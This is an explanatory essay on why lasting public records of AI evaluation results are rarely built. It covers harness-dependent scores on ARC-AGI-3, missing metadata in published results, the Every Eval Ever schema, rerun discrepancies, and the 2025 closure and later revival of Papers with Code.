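# Why lasting public records of AI evaluations are rarely built and kept up

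## What would a cumulative public record of AI evaluations be?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, using a stated task and a scoring rule. Companies evaluate models before releasing them, academics run evaluations to compare models, and some independent organisations test models after release. Evaluators use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to give many systems the same test. The results appear in research papers, on company blogs, in the documents that developers publish alongside a model, and in public rankings. Very few of these results are collected in one place where a reader could look up a model, see every result anyone has obtained for it, and check the methods used.

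A cumulative public record would be an open store of results from many sources. Someone would maintain it, add to it and correct it, and its entries would stay comparable over time. Tracing a single score from test to headline gives a good idea of what the record would have to hold.

### One score, from task to headline

In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

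ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The system under test has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that built the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among those who finished. The foundation publishes some of the games and holds others back because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination can let a model answer from memory when the test is meant to measure reasoning. Astra's score came from a "semi-private" set, which the foundation sends to model providers only if they agree to retain no data.

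A model cannot play these games without a harness, the software that feeds tasks to a model, collects its answers and scores them. ARC Prize used two, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

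An earlier post, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), explains why the harness matters so much here. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

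The model's own settings can also differ between evaluation runs, where a run is one execution of an evaluation on one system with particular settings. The foundation ran Astra at six levels of "reasoning effort" in each of two harnesses, making twelve runs of one model on one benchmark, with scores from 17.5% to 99.9%. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort at "none" but only 17.5% at "low". ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, not an average, so the table doesn't show whether that drop reflects the model's behavior or chance.

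OpenAI's launch post included none of this in its sentence saying that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that leading systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage, including that outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still an enormous jump. Other figures also circulated. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, and François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, gave 66% for the Standard harness. By late November, the results summary on ARC Prize's own site listed GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same column, with no column for the harness.

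Both of Astra's main scores are correct. The foundation wants to know how models compare under identical conditions, while OpenAI argues that an evaluation should use the settings its customers use. A public record can include both scores without settling that dispute, but it has to keep them separate and attach the metadata a reader needs to interpret each one: model version, prompt, settings, harness, and who ran the test.

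### Tests, leaderboards, registers and records

People use the phrase "evaluation database" for several different things, and a field can have plenty of some but lack others.

A collection of tests holds questions and scoring code but may contain no results. A typical entry is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. People can use the same questions and still run different tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four software libraries that include GPQA-Diamond and finds four different prompts, with default temperatures (the setting for how random a model's output is) ranging from 0 to 1.

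A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by score on one or more benchmarks. Its readers mostly want to know which systems are ahead today, and its operators manage it for that purpose. ARC Prize, for instance, reserves the right to "unlist" old models from its verified leaderboard. This is reasonable for a current ranking, but it removes data that people need to study change over time.

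A register lists systems or evaluations and points to where each is documented. It may include results, but it could be complete and up to date without any scores. The European Union's AI Act provides for a register of high-risk systems.

A record of results stores the evaluation runs themselves. For example, OpenEval, an open repository, stores the model's response, the settings and the score for each test question. Researchers call this item-level data, as opposed to an average over the whole test. If someone discovers years later that a question had the wrong answer key, they can drop it and recompute every score, which they couldn't do from a leaderboard. OpenEval has more than 225,000 questions and 8 million responses from 64 benchmarks.

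### Five conditions for a cumulative record

A public record of AI evaluations is cumulative if later work can build on it, which requires more than storing results. The results have to persist, models and tests need stable names, and each result needs enough metadata to be compared with others. People also have to be able to correct a result without erasing it, and someone has to be responsible for the whole record.

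Keeping results matters most when they look obsolete. The best listed score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.78% in early July 2026 to 100% in November. The benchmark is then no longer useful for ranking the leading models, but the early low scores become its most interesting results because the trend can't be measured without them.

The names of models and tests cause more trouble than an outsider would expect. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" depending on the source, and a computer will treat those as three models. The paper also gives the example of a statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, when the score is actually for a particular version, MATH-500, as reported by one testing company.

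The amount of metadata a record needs depends on the test. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 reasonable configurations, varying the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and the way the harness extracted the answer. One model's score ranged from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration. For agents, systems that use tools to carry out longer tasks, scores can depend heavily on the harness, often called a scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. It compares that gap with the 2 to 4 points that papers commonly report as progress. But when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one recent reasoning model on GPQA-Diamond,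 scores ranged only from 74% to 80%, a difference too small to be statistically significant on 198 questions. Evaluators often cannot tell in advance which settings will matter, which is a reason to record them all in a schema, an agreed list of fields with their formats, so that software can sort and filter the results.

In a cumulative record, a correction does not erase the earlier figure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. According to The Next Web, Forlini compared archived snapshots and found five altered metrics. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. There may be innocent reasons. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Forlini that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a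 launch, and suggested a norm that companies state what they changed. But someone who read the post after a change would have seen no sign of the earlier figure. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for the shared database of the same name under which accepted entries never change. A correction is added as a new entry linked to the old one, and a retracted entry stays in place with a flag and a reason. No real dispute had yet tested the procedure when the paper was written.

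Responsibility means having a custodian, an organisation that answers for keeping the record running, and upkeep, the continuing work of fixing, updating, checking and hosting it. The ARC Prize Foundation has a named president, a public list of donors and a panel of academics who review its methods. It has to configure and run each new model it chooses to test, and it plans a new version of its benchmark roughly every year as the old questions leak. Even so, its written policies can lag behind its practice. Its testing policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but the cheapest Astra run in the published results cost $17,332.

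The table applies the five conditions to four common places where results appear. In a system card, a company describes how it tested a model and what risks it found. The entries for papers and system cards describe typical cases, and individual papers and cards do better or worse.

| Condition | Benchmark paper | Company's system card | Leaderboard: ARC Prize | Shared database: Every Eval Ever |
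|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results persist | Yes, as a fixed document | While the company keeps it online | Partly; old models may drop off | Yes |
| Stable names | Vary from paper to paper | The company's own | Consistent within the site | A naming rule for models and a unique ID for each file of results |
| Enough metadata | Sometimes, in prose that software cannot easily read | Often thin | Good in the detailed results, thin in the summary | Fields exist, but contributors often cannot fill them |
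| Correction without erasure | A new version or an erratum | No common procedure | A public note, though the invalid result may go | Yes, by design |
| Someone responsible | The authors, while they stay interested | The company, which has a stake in the result | A nonprofit foundation | A group of core maintainers |

The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel (also a lead author of *Evaluation Cards*) and Mike Hardy looked up OpenAI's internal hallucination test in Astra's system card. The Next Web quotes them as finding "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. Such gaps carry over into a shared database, which takes much of its content from papers, company documents and leaderboards. No schema can recover a setting that the original evaluator never wrote down.

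### Who would use it

Researchers could use such a record to study how much of a year's improvement on programming tests came from better models and how much from better scaffolds. Doing this now usually requires rerunning the tests, which is expensive.

A company choosing a product might ask which combination of model and scaffold does the job for the least money. Some results in Every Eval Ever already make this comparison possible. On one agent benchmark, two scaffolds running the same model both scored 45.1%, but one cost about $111 in total and the other about $166.

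A regulator would want to know whether anyone besides the developer has obtained the result the developer reports, so the record must separate first-party results, which come from the developer, from third-party results, which come from anyone else. When Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff, all the policy participants brought up who had reported a score. A journalist could also use the record to check whether two numbers in a press release came from the same evaluation harness, which would have prevented the comparison that spread worldwide in September.

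Any number of people could use the same public record of AI evaluations without leaving less for others, and once it was open, it would be hard to keep anyone from using it. Economists call this a public good, and Batzner and colleagues apply the term to evaluation infrastructure in general.

Partial records of this kind exist, including OpenEval, Every Eval Ever and Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub, which combines Epoch AI's own runs with outside results and gives a source for each data point. The question is therefore why such records have come late, remain incomplete and often do not last. Every Eval Ever, which its creators describe as the first shared schema and crowdsourced repository for evaluation results, appeared only in 2026, five years after the publication of MMLU, one of the benchmarks whose scores it collects. It works best for text-based tests of single models and only partly supports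 human preference votes or groups of agents. Papers with Code, for years the best-known public index of machine-learning results, closed in 2025.

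## Why can scattered results not simply be added together?

Most published evaluation results lack information that anyone merging them would need. Reuel and colleagues measured this gap in the *Evaluation Cards* audit, using a collection that held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, as of 4 June 2026. The results came through Every Eval Ever, which takes in logs from evaluation harnesses, copies of public leaderboards and files that people contribute directly. The team also had descriptions of 211 of the benchmarks, which software had compiled from papers and dataset pages. The collection leans towards English-language tests and leading models, and it omits results that nobody has contributed or copied, so the audit's percentages describe only results that were easy to obtain.

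### What is missing from published results

The team treated each combination of model, benchmark and metric as one unit, which gave 50,461 units. It checked each for two basic settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output, and 48,698 units (96.5%) lacked at least one. A result could pass this check without reporting the prompt, the random seed or the hardware. For agents, the team also looked for an evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's run, and no agentic result had either. Without the temperature, nobody can repeat an evaluation exactly or tell whether two evaluations used the same settings. The score may still be correct, though, and Epoch AI's runs on GPQA-Diamond suggest that temperature sometimes hardly matters.

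Developers' own reports gave the least detail. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had published a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained only 16.6% of them on average.

The audit also checked each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 items, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of them. This median mostly reflects how far the cataloguing had progressed, since two-thirds of the benchmarks had no compiled description. Among the benchmarks on which someone had tested GPT-5, those with a description had 93% of the items and the rest had 11%.

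For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second party's result to compare it with. Popular tests more often have results from several organisations. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, 166 of 401 models had results from at least two. Developer-only results are most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%), where outside testers do more of the reporting.

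How often do reporters disagree when there is more than one? The audit gives two figures, 7.2% and 51.9%, which look contradictory. Both count a disagreement when scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points on a test marked out of 100. What differs is the denominator:

- The 7.2% is a share of the roughly 900 pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter. A pair counts once if any metric on it diverges, which comes to about 65 pairs.
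- The 51.9% is a share of 181 "metric groups", in which at least two organisations had scored the same model on the same metric. In 94 of them the scores diverged.

The likeliest explanation is that in most of the 900 pairs the reporters never gave the same metric. Those pairs have no scores to compare, and the 7.2% figure in effect counts them as agreement. About half is a better estimate of how often comparable scores differ, although it rests on only 181 cases and on a threshold that ignores sampling noise. Some of the gaps are wide. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

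All these counts change over time. On 11 November 2026, Reuel and colleagues' live site showed 134,652 combinations, of which 78% lacked at least one setting, and a 21% rate of divergence between parties. These figures are weak evidence that reporting improved over the summer, because the mix of sources had changed (one suite, aiXamine, now supplies 311 benchmarks) and the site's checks may differ from those in the June paper.

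Batzner and colleagues examined a larger collection, Every Eval Ever, which held about 230,000 results in 31 formats on 4 May 2026. They measured how often each field was filled in, giving every format equal weight. The model's name was always recorded, a link to the source 96% of the time, and an identifier for the metric 77%. The number of samples was recorded only 30% of the time, the platform that served the model 27%, and temperature and maximum output 23% each. Counted by rows instead of formats, the platform is known for only about 2%. The research-paper site alphaXiv contributed 71% of the rows, and papers seldom mention the platform.

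### The same questions, marked by different software

The best-known mismatch dates from 2023. One published score for Meta's model LLaMA 65B was 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, but a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard gave it 48.8%. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face traced the gap to the test's code, which existed in three versions: the original from the Berkeley team that wrote MMLU, one in Stanford's evaluation suite HELM, and one in the research group EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which the leaderboard used.

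Code can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, by comparing the probabilities of each option's full text, or by having the model write an answer and looking for the right letter. Suppose the correct answer is C, and the model gives C a higher probability than the other letters but gives the word "The" a higher probability still. Comparing the letters would mark the model right, but checking its written answer would mark it wrong because it would write "The" instead of C.

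The choice affected the order of the models as well as their scores. Analytics India Magazine reported that when the researchers averaged the scores from the three versions, Falcon, a rival open model, fell below LLaMA. Accounts also differ on which code produced the 63.7%. Batzner and colleagues credit HELM, while Analytics India Magazine credits the original Berkeley code. Both could be right if the two gave nearly the same number, but readers cannot tell from "63.7% on MMLU" alone which code was used.

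One remedy is for a single organisation to rerun all the evaluations the same way. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tested the major models with the same five worked examples per subject and required each model to write out the letter of its answer. It published every prompt and prediction, although Anthropic's Claude still needed its own prompt.

### One word for several quantities

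Sometimes evaluation programs differ only in what they call the result. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely continuations. Researchers who compress models to make them cheaper to run often measure the damage by the model's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

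The calculation adds up the model's prediction error over the whole text (the summed cross-entropy, L), divides by the length of the text and takes the exponential. The difficulty is in the length. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a text has both a number of tokens, T, and a number of words, W:

token perplexity = exp(L / T)

word perplexity = exp(L / W)

Because L / W is the same as (L / T) × (T / W), it follows that:

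word perplexity = (token perplexity)^(T / W)

Batzner and colleagues give two perplexities for Llama-2-7B on WikiText. A script that came with the compression method GPTQ gives 5.47 per token, and EleutherAI's harness gives 8.79 per word. The ratio of their logarithms, ln 8.79 / ln 5.47, implies that Llama's tokeniser cuts WikiText into about 1.28 tokens per word. Someone who compared a compressed model's word perplexity with the original's token perplexity would report severe damage where there might be none.

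The same calculation shows a problem with comparing different models by token. An older model, OPT-6.7B, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies only about 1.05 tokens per word. Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word. Part of Llama's apparent lead comes from cutting the text into smaller pieces, each of which is easier to predict.

This obstacle yields to arithmetic, provided that someone recorded which perplexity it was and the analyst can count the tokens.

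### Scores that depend on the setup

No formula converts scores between the two ARC-AGI-3 test setups. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026, at 100.00%. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's fuller account, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

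On the summary page, GPT-6.2 appears barely better than GPT-6, which has 99.95%. On the Standard harness, it gained 7.6 points, rising to 70.3% from the 62.7% that ARC Prize gives as the earlier Astra's best score. The order of the leading models also changes. The summary page puts GPT-6.2 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has 97.72%, but Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup, above GPT-6.2's 70.3%.

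A score from a standard setup is not necessarily fair, because the same setup can suit one company's models better than another's. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's dispute with ARC Prize in July over GPT-5.6 Sol's low score centered on whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available through Claude's.

Results from CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which agents try to reproduce published research, suggest that an analyst cannot correct for a harness by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score. In the entries that Batzner and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the Claude Code harness and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1%, compared with 42.2% with Claude Code. A correction estimated from one model would widen the gap between the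 other model's two scores.

Gaps this large are not typical. On 11 November, the site run by Reuel and colleagues flagged 475 of 2,761 groups (17%) in which results under different setups diverged. With the settings missing, an analyst cannot tell which results are affected.

### Deciding what counts as the same model or test

Before adding up GPT-4's results, someone has to decide which labels in different sources refer to it. Reuel and colleagues wrote software that converts each label to lower case, strips the punctuation and looks it up in a table of known aliases. If that fails, the software removes a few known suffixes and tries again. A label that still has no match stays in the data unchanged for a person to review.

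The team checked 200 labels of each type by hand. The software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks, but it would probably do worse on new data because the team had refined the rules on the same collection. Mislabeling a benchmark can create a false disagreement by treating two different tests as the same, or hide a real one by treating the same test as two.

Listing one model under two spellings distorts even simple counts. In the list of most-tested models that Batzner and colleagues published, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has 604. Combined, they would have 1,214 runs and take second place from GPT-4, which has 1,211.

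Merging results too freely also causes problems. The "0613" in "gpt-4-0613" marks a dated snapshot, which may behave differently from earlier and later ones. The matching software files dated versions under the general name and keeps the date in a separate field. It also merges compressed copies of a model with the original, which suits someone ranking models but not someone studying compression. The audit's largest disagreement on MMLU-Pro may be partly due to naming. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and the organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the label doesn't identify which one each organisation tested.

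Collections of tests can also lead to double counting. One HELM entry for GPT-4o contains five benchmark scores and a sixth line, "Mean score", of 0.634. A program that averaged all six lines would count the five tests twice. Reuel and colleagues therefore place every score in a hierarchy with five levels: a family of benchmarks, a collection, a benchmark, a part of the benchmark and a metric. They mark averages like this one so that the software leaves them out of totals.

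### When a second run gives a different answer

Good records don't guarantee that a second run will match the first. Batzner and colleagues reran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with Stanford's official records, question by question. They paired the questions using a hash, a short code computed from the text of the prompt and its correct answer, which changes if the text does. Of the 42 comparisons, 39 lined up and three did not. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the scores as having "aligned nicely" overall.

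All three failures involved Entity-Matching, a test of whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but none of the questions were the same. HELM builds a table of candidate pairs and samples from it with a fixed random seed, which should give everyone the same questions. But a newer version of pandas, a widely used data library, put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed selected different pairs. Anyone who matched the results by identification number would have compared unrelated questions in all 1,000 cases without seeing an error message.

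Pythia's official score on a test of reasoning in plain English was zero. The model had produced answers, but each began with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the signal to stop, so the software cut every answer to nothing before marking it. A rerun that used different software to serve the model got non-empty answers and low scores above zero. Anyone who includes the official score in an average is counting a fault in the evaluation setup as a lack of reasoning ability.

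WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, showed agreement of about 92% for all three models. Its settings call for random sampling, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability p of getting a question right on any one run, two runs agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two runs would agree on 50% of questions at p = 0.5 and on 92% at p = 0.04. If p varies between questions, agreement is higher than the average p would suggest, because very easy and very hard questions come out the same way each time. Agreement of 92% can therefore occur without a fault in either run. The comparison was also inexact, because the official files hold one answer per question and the reruns hold five.

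Smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the team could not find the cause. The study covered small models that anyone can download, on tests with one prompt and one response, which is close to the easiest case to rerun.

### A common form for results

Every Eval Ever handles this variety by giving each evaluation run a file with the same layout. The table follows a real entry, which Reuel and colleagues reproduce. The entry records an April 2026 test of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA-Diamond, run by the AI company Writer.

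| Block of the schema | What it records | Entry for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, how it reached the database, and the evaluator's relationship to the developer | Writer, Inc.; a third party |
| Model | Developer and model name, and the platform or software that served the model | moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking; a note names SGLang, a program for serving models |
| Configuration | Temperature, maximum output, prompt template and similar settings | No temperature or output limit |
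| Results | Dataset, metric, the metric's range and direction, score and uncertainty | GPQA Diamond; accuracy from 0 to 1, higher is better; 0.8434 |

The source block separates numbers copied from a paper or leaderboard from those taken directly from a run's logs. The model block matters because the same weights can give different outputs on different platforms. The metric's direction, meaning whether higher or lower is better, needs recording because 0.31 is a good score on a measure of toxic language and a poor one on many programming tests, and a program can't determine which from the number alone. An optional companion file holds the prompt, response and score for each question, and for agents it also holds a record of their tool use.

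GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 0.8434 means 167 correct answers. The entry also shows that Writer took the questions from a copy on Hugging Face rather than the benchmark authors' own dataset, so an analyst can check that the two match. This entry is fairly careful and comes from an outside tester, but it would still fail the June audit's test for basic settings.

Contributors don't have to fill in all this by hand, because converters translate the logs of three common harnesses: HELM, EleutherAI's, and Inspect AI, from the UK's AI Security Institute. But the converters can introduce errors. When the EleutherAI log has no numeric score for a question, the converter enters zero and marks the answer incorrect. When the HELM converter can't find the date of a run, it uses the date someone retrieved the results. Both values look like real data to anyone who hasn't read the converter's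 documentation.

The schema allows blanks because requiring complete entries would have left the database almost empty. Of the 50,461 combinations in the June audit, only 1,763 had the basic settings. IBM Research says the project accepts incomplete entries to keep valuable data in the system. If nobody knows a setting, the software leaves the field empty instead of filling in a likely value.

One objection to accepting results without their settings is that evaluators then have little reason to supply them. Jan Batzner, who co-leads the project, expects reporting to improve once the community has a standard. Reuel and colleagues point out that earlier checklists, which asked evaluators to fill in new forms, never caught on widely, and they prefer to show readers what is missing. It is still unknown whether this will change anyone's behavior, but the experience with checklists favors collecting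 the data first.

The database also gives each run its own random identifier, and the checking software warns of likely duplicates but doesn't reject them. LLaMA 65B's scores of 63.7% and 48.8% can both be valid entries, with the harness named in each. If a third score is submitted without naming its harness, the database accepts it with a warning, and analysts who need to know the harness can exclude that score.

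Papers often reprint scores from earlier papers, so a single run can enter the database several times through different tables, and a simple average would give it extra weight. The right way to remove duplicates depends on the question, so the analyst has to do it. Someone measuring how much scores vary from run to run needs every repeat, while someone ranking models wants one result per model. Batzner and colleagues plan to supply standard tools for removing duplicates but had not done so when they wrote the paper.

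### The case for keeping every answer

Many of these problems were discovered only because someone had kept the individual answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-Level Benchmark Data*, that evaluation can't become a proper science without these answers. OpenEval follows the same principle. It organizes its files by question and attaches every model's response, whereas Every Eval Ever organizes its files by run.

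One of its sample entries contains a conversation from WildBench, a benchmark based on real users' requests, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview's reply and a score of 0.78. The entry also shows that another model, GPT-4o, scored the reply using a checklist. If GPT-4o later turns out to be a lenient scorer, someone can rescore the stored reply.

Individual answers also make comparisons more precise without further testing. Suppose two models take the same 200-question test and score 80% and 84%. If we have only those averages and treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be luck. But suppose the stored answers show that the models differed on only 12 questions, and that the stronger model got 10 of them right. The standard error then falls to about 1.7 points, and the gap is more than twice the standard error.

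A further use comes from educational testing. Item response theory estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is 2 units higher. Because this method accounts for difficulty, its estimate of a model's ability depends less directly on whether the model got an easy set of questions. Analysts need this when different evaluators have used different parts of a test.

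Batzner and colleagues applied the method to three datasets: GPQA-Diamond, with 69 models; JudgeBench, which tests models as graders, with 55; and Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game, with 46. The Wordle puzzles appeared harder and more varied, and the team expects them to keep separating models after GPQA-Diamond has saturated. But they fitted each dataset separately, so each has its own zero point and comparisons between datasets are only rough. Putting all three on one scale would require models that were run on more than one of the tests, with matching names and known settings.

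The main argument against publishing every question and answer is contamination. Benchmarks that depend on secrecy, such as ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set, can't post their files. Publishing a score and a hash for each question might partly solve this. Others could then confirm that two runs had used the same questions without being able to read them, but they could not check the marking.

### Settings that nobody wrote down

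The HELM entry for GPT-4o lists both the harness version and the platform as "unknown", and no schema can supply the missing values.

An outsider can sometimes reconstruct what happened. Batzner and colleagues explained the Entity-Matching failure by running HELM again with the older version of pandas, and they found Pythia's missing answers because lower-level logs from the official run had survived. They had public code and models they could download. But when a three-year-old paper reports a score for a commercial model, there may be no logs, and its authors may not remember which settings they used. Running the test again costs money and produces a new result without showing how the old one was obtained. If the developer has since withdrawn the model, nobody can run it.

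## What became of the public records that were built?

For several years, Papers with Code was the closest thing AI had to a cumulative public record. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018 as a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code. It soon added results tables, each covering one task, dataset and metric, so a reader could see which method scored best and open its paper and code.

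### How Papers with Code grew

By early 2019 the site had more than 500 of these tables. Most of its data came from its own annotation team, as Tian reported in *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features*. The team had hand-sorted more than 1,600 abstracts from the last three months of 2018 alone, and it also drew on projects with open licences. Authors and outsiders could submit results, anyone could edit an entry, and the site kept a version history. The developers released AxCell, a tool that extracts results from the tables in papers, on the Papers with Code GitHub account. An explainer by the online-course company Coursera describes a site that stayed current without a central editorial team, which doesn't match Tian's account of its heavy reliance on staff in the early period.

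Facebook, now Meta, acquired Papers with Code in December 2019, and the site told users it would "remain a neutral, open and free resource". It then became part of how the field publishes. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, included the site's checklist for releasing code in its 2020 submission process, according to Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). In October 2020 arXiv, where most machine-learning papers first appear, added a "Code" tab that drew on the site. At its peak the site had 9,327 benchmarks, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). Codesota presents itself as the site's successor, so it has an interest in how people remember the original.

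### The closure in July 2025

Meta shut the site on 24 or 25 July 2025 without warning. Users first saw error messages and were then redirected to other websites. According to an article by TIB, a German national library, reposted on home.social's *#papers-with-code* page, the redirect led to the project's GitHub page. According to Codesota, it led to Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open AI models. The site may have redirected to each in turn. The accounts also differ on when Hugging Face announced that it would build a replacement with Meta. Coursera dates the announcement to the day after the closure, and TIB to about a month after the site disappeared.

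Neither TIB nor Codesota reports any explanation from Meta. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) treats the closure as an example of what happens when maintaining a resource no longer fits its host's priorities. This is an inference from the outcome, but there are signs that Meta had neglected the site for some time. Codesota writes that the late tables had become unreliable and that questions on GitHub went unanswered. One of the project's most popular tools, a countdown to conference deadlines, needed someone to keep adding new dates, but Papers with Code's GitHub account shows its last update in September 2024, ten months before the site closed.

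### What survived

López-Moreno and colleagues write that the information lost is "not fully recoverable". They list old benchmark tables, datasets and links to independent code, and say that links contributed by third parties were not preserved. The surviving files contradict much of this. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds five tables, which Hugging Face describes as a copy of the project's public data from the end of July:

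- about 576,000 papers with their abstracts
- 300,000 links between papers and code
- 15,000 datasets
- 8,730 methods
- 2,250 rows of evaluation tables

Hugging Face's *links between paper and code* table includes at least some third-party links. Its first row connects a 2016 physics paper about radiation near rotating black holes to a repository that the table marks as unofficial and not mentioned in the paper.

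The project grouped its results by task, so one row of its evaluation tables can contain several benchmarks. The gap between the 2,250 rows and Codesota's count of 9,327 benchmarks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many benchmarks were lost. The archive has far more datasets than the 5,628 that Codesota counts, which suggests that Codesota's figures come from an older snapshot.

The website is gone, along with its search and live tables. Programs that fetched results through its API stopped working, and Codesota's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* advises their owners to switch to a different service. The archive also seems to have lost much of the history behind the entries. The table of links has ten columns, but none records who added a link or when, and none of the five tables is an edit history. Someone who doubts an old score can still look up the paper, but not the discussion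 or corrections that led to the entry.

Papers with Code's data survived because it had an open licence and other people copied it. The download addresses in the site's instructions all pointed to its own domain, so they offered little protection if the domain was lost. In 2021, TIB had imported benchmarks into its Open Research Knowledge Graph, a public database of research findings. A public institution supports that copy, but it needs researchers to contribute newer results, as TIB asks them to do in its article. Commercial projects have also reused the data. According to Coursera, the company Wizwand built its first version directly on it, then rebuilt its comparison system because results that looked comparable often weren't.

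In mid-May 2026 Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, relaunched Papers with Code at a new web address. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reported that the site had about 3,000 results a week later. Software does much of the collecting. Work on the site was continuing in August, when *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (Rogge, 2026) described its new search engine.

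The revival and the main archive therefore both depend on Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy for $12.9 billion on 3 September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". Papers with Code's users received a very similar promise in 2019. Nvidia also releases its own models, so it would host records that compare its products with those of its competitors.

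### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Papers with Code mostly collected scores that other people had reported. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ran the tests itself, on any open model people submitted. This approach avoids many of the mismatches that come from combining results from different sources, but the host has to pay for every run and fix every mistake. For example, a user asked in Weyaxi's thread *About GSM8K Scores* why some models' scores on a set of school maths problems were suddenly rising. The leaderboard's team replied that it was rerunning about 150 models because a bug had lowered their scores.

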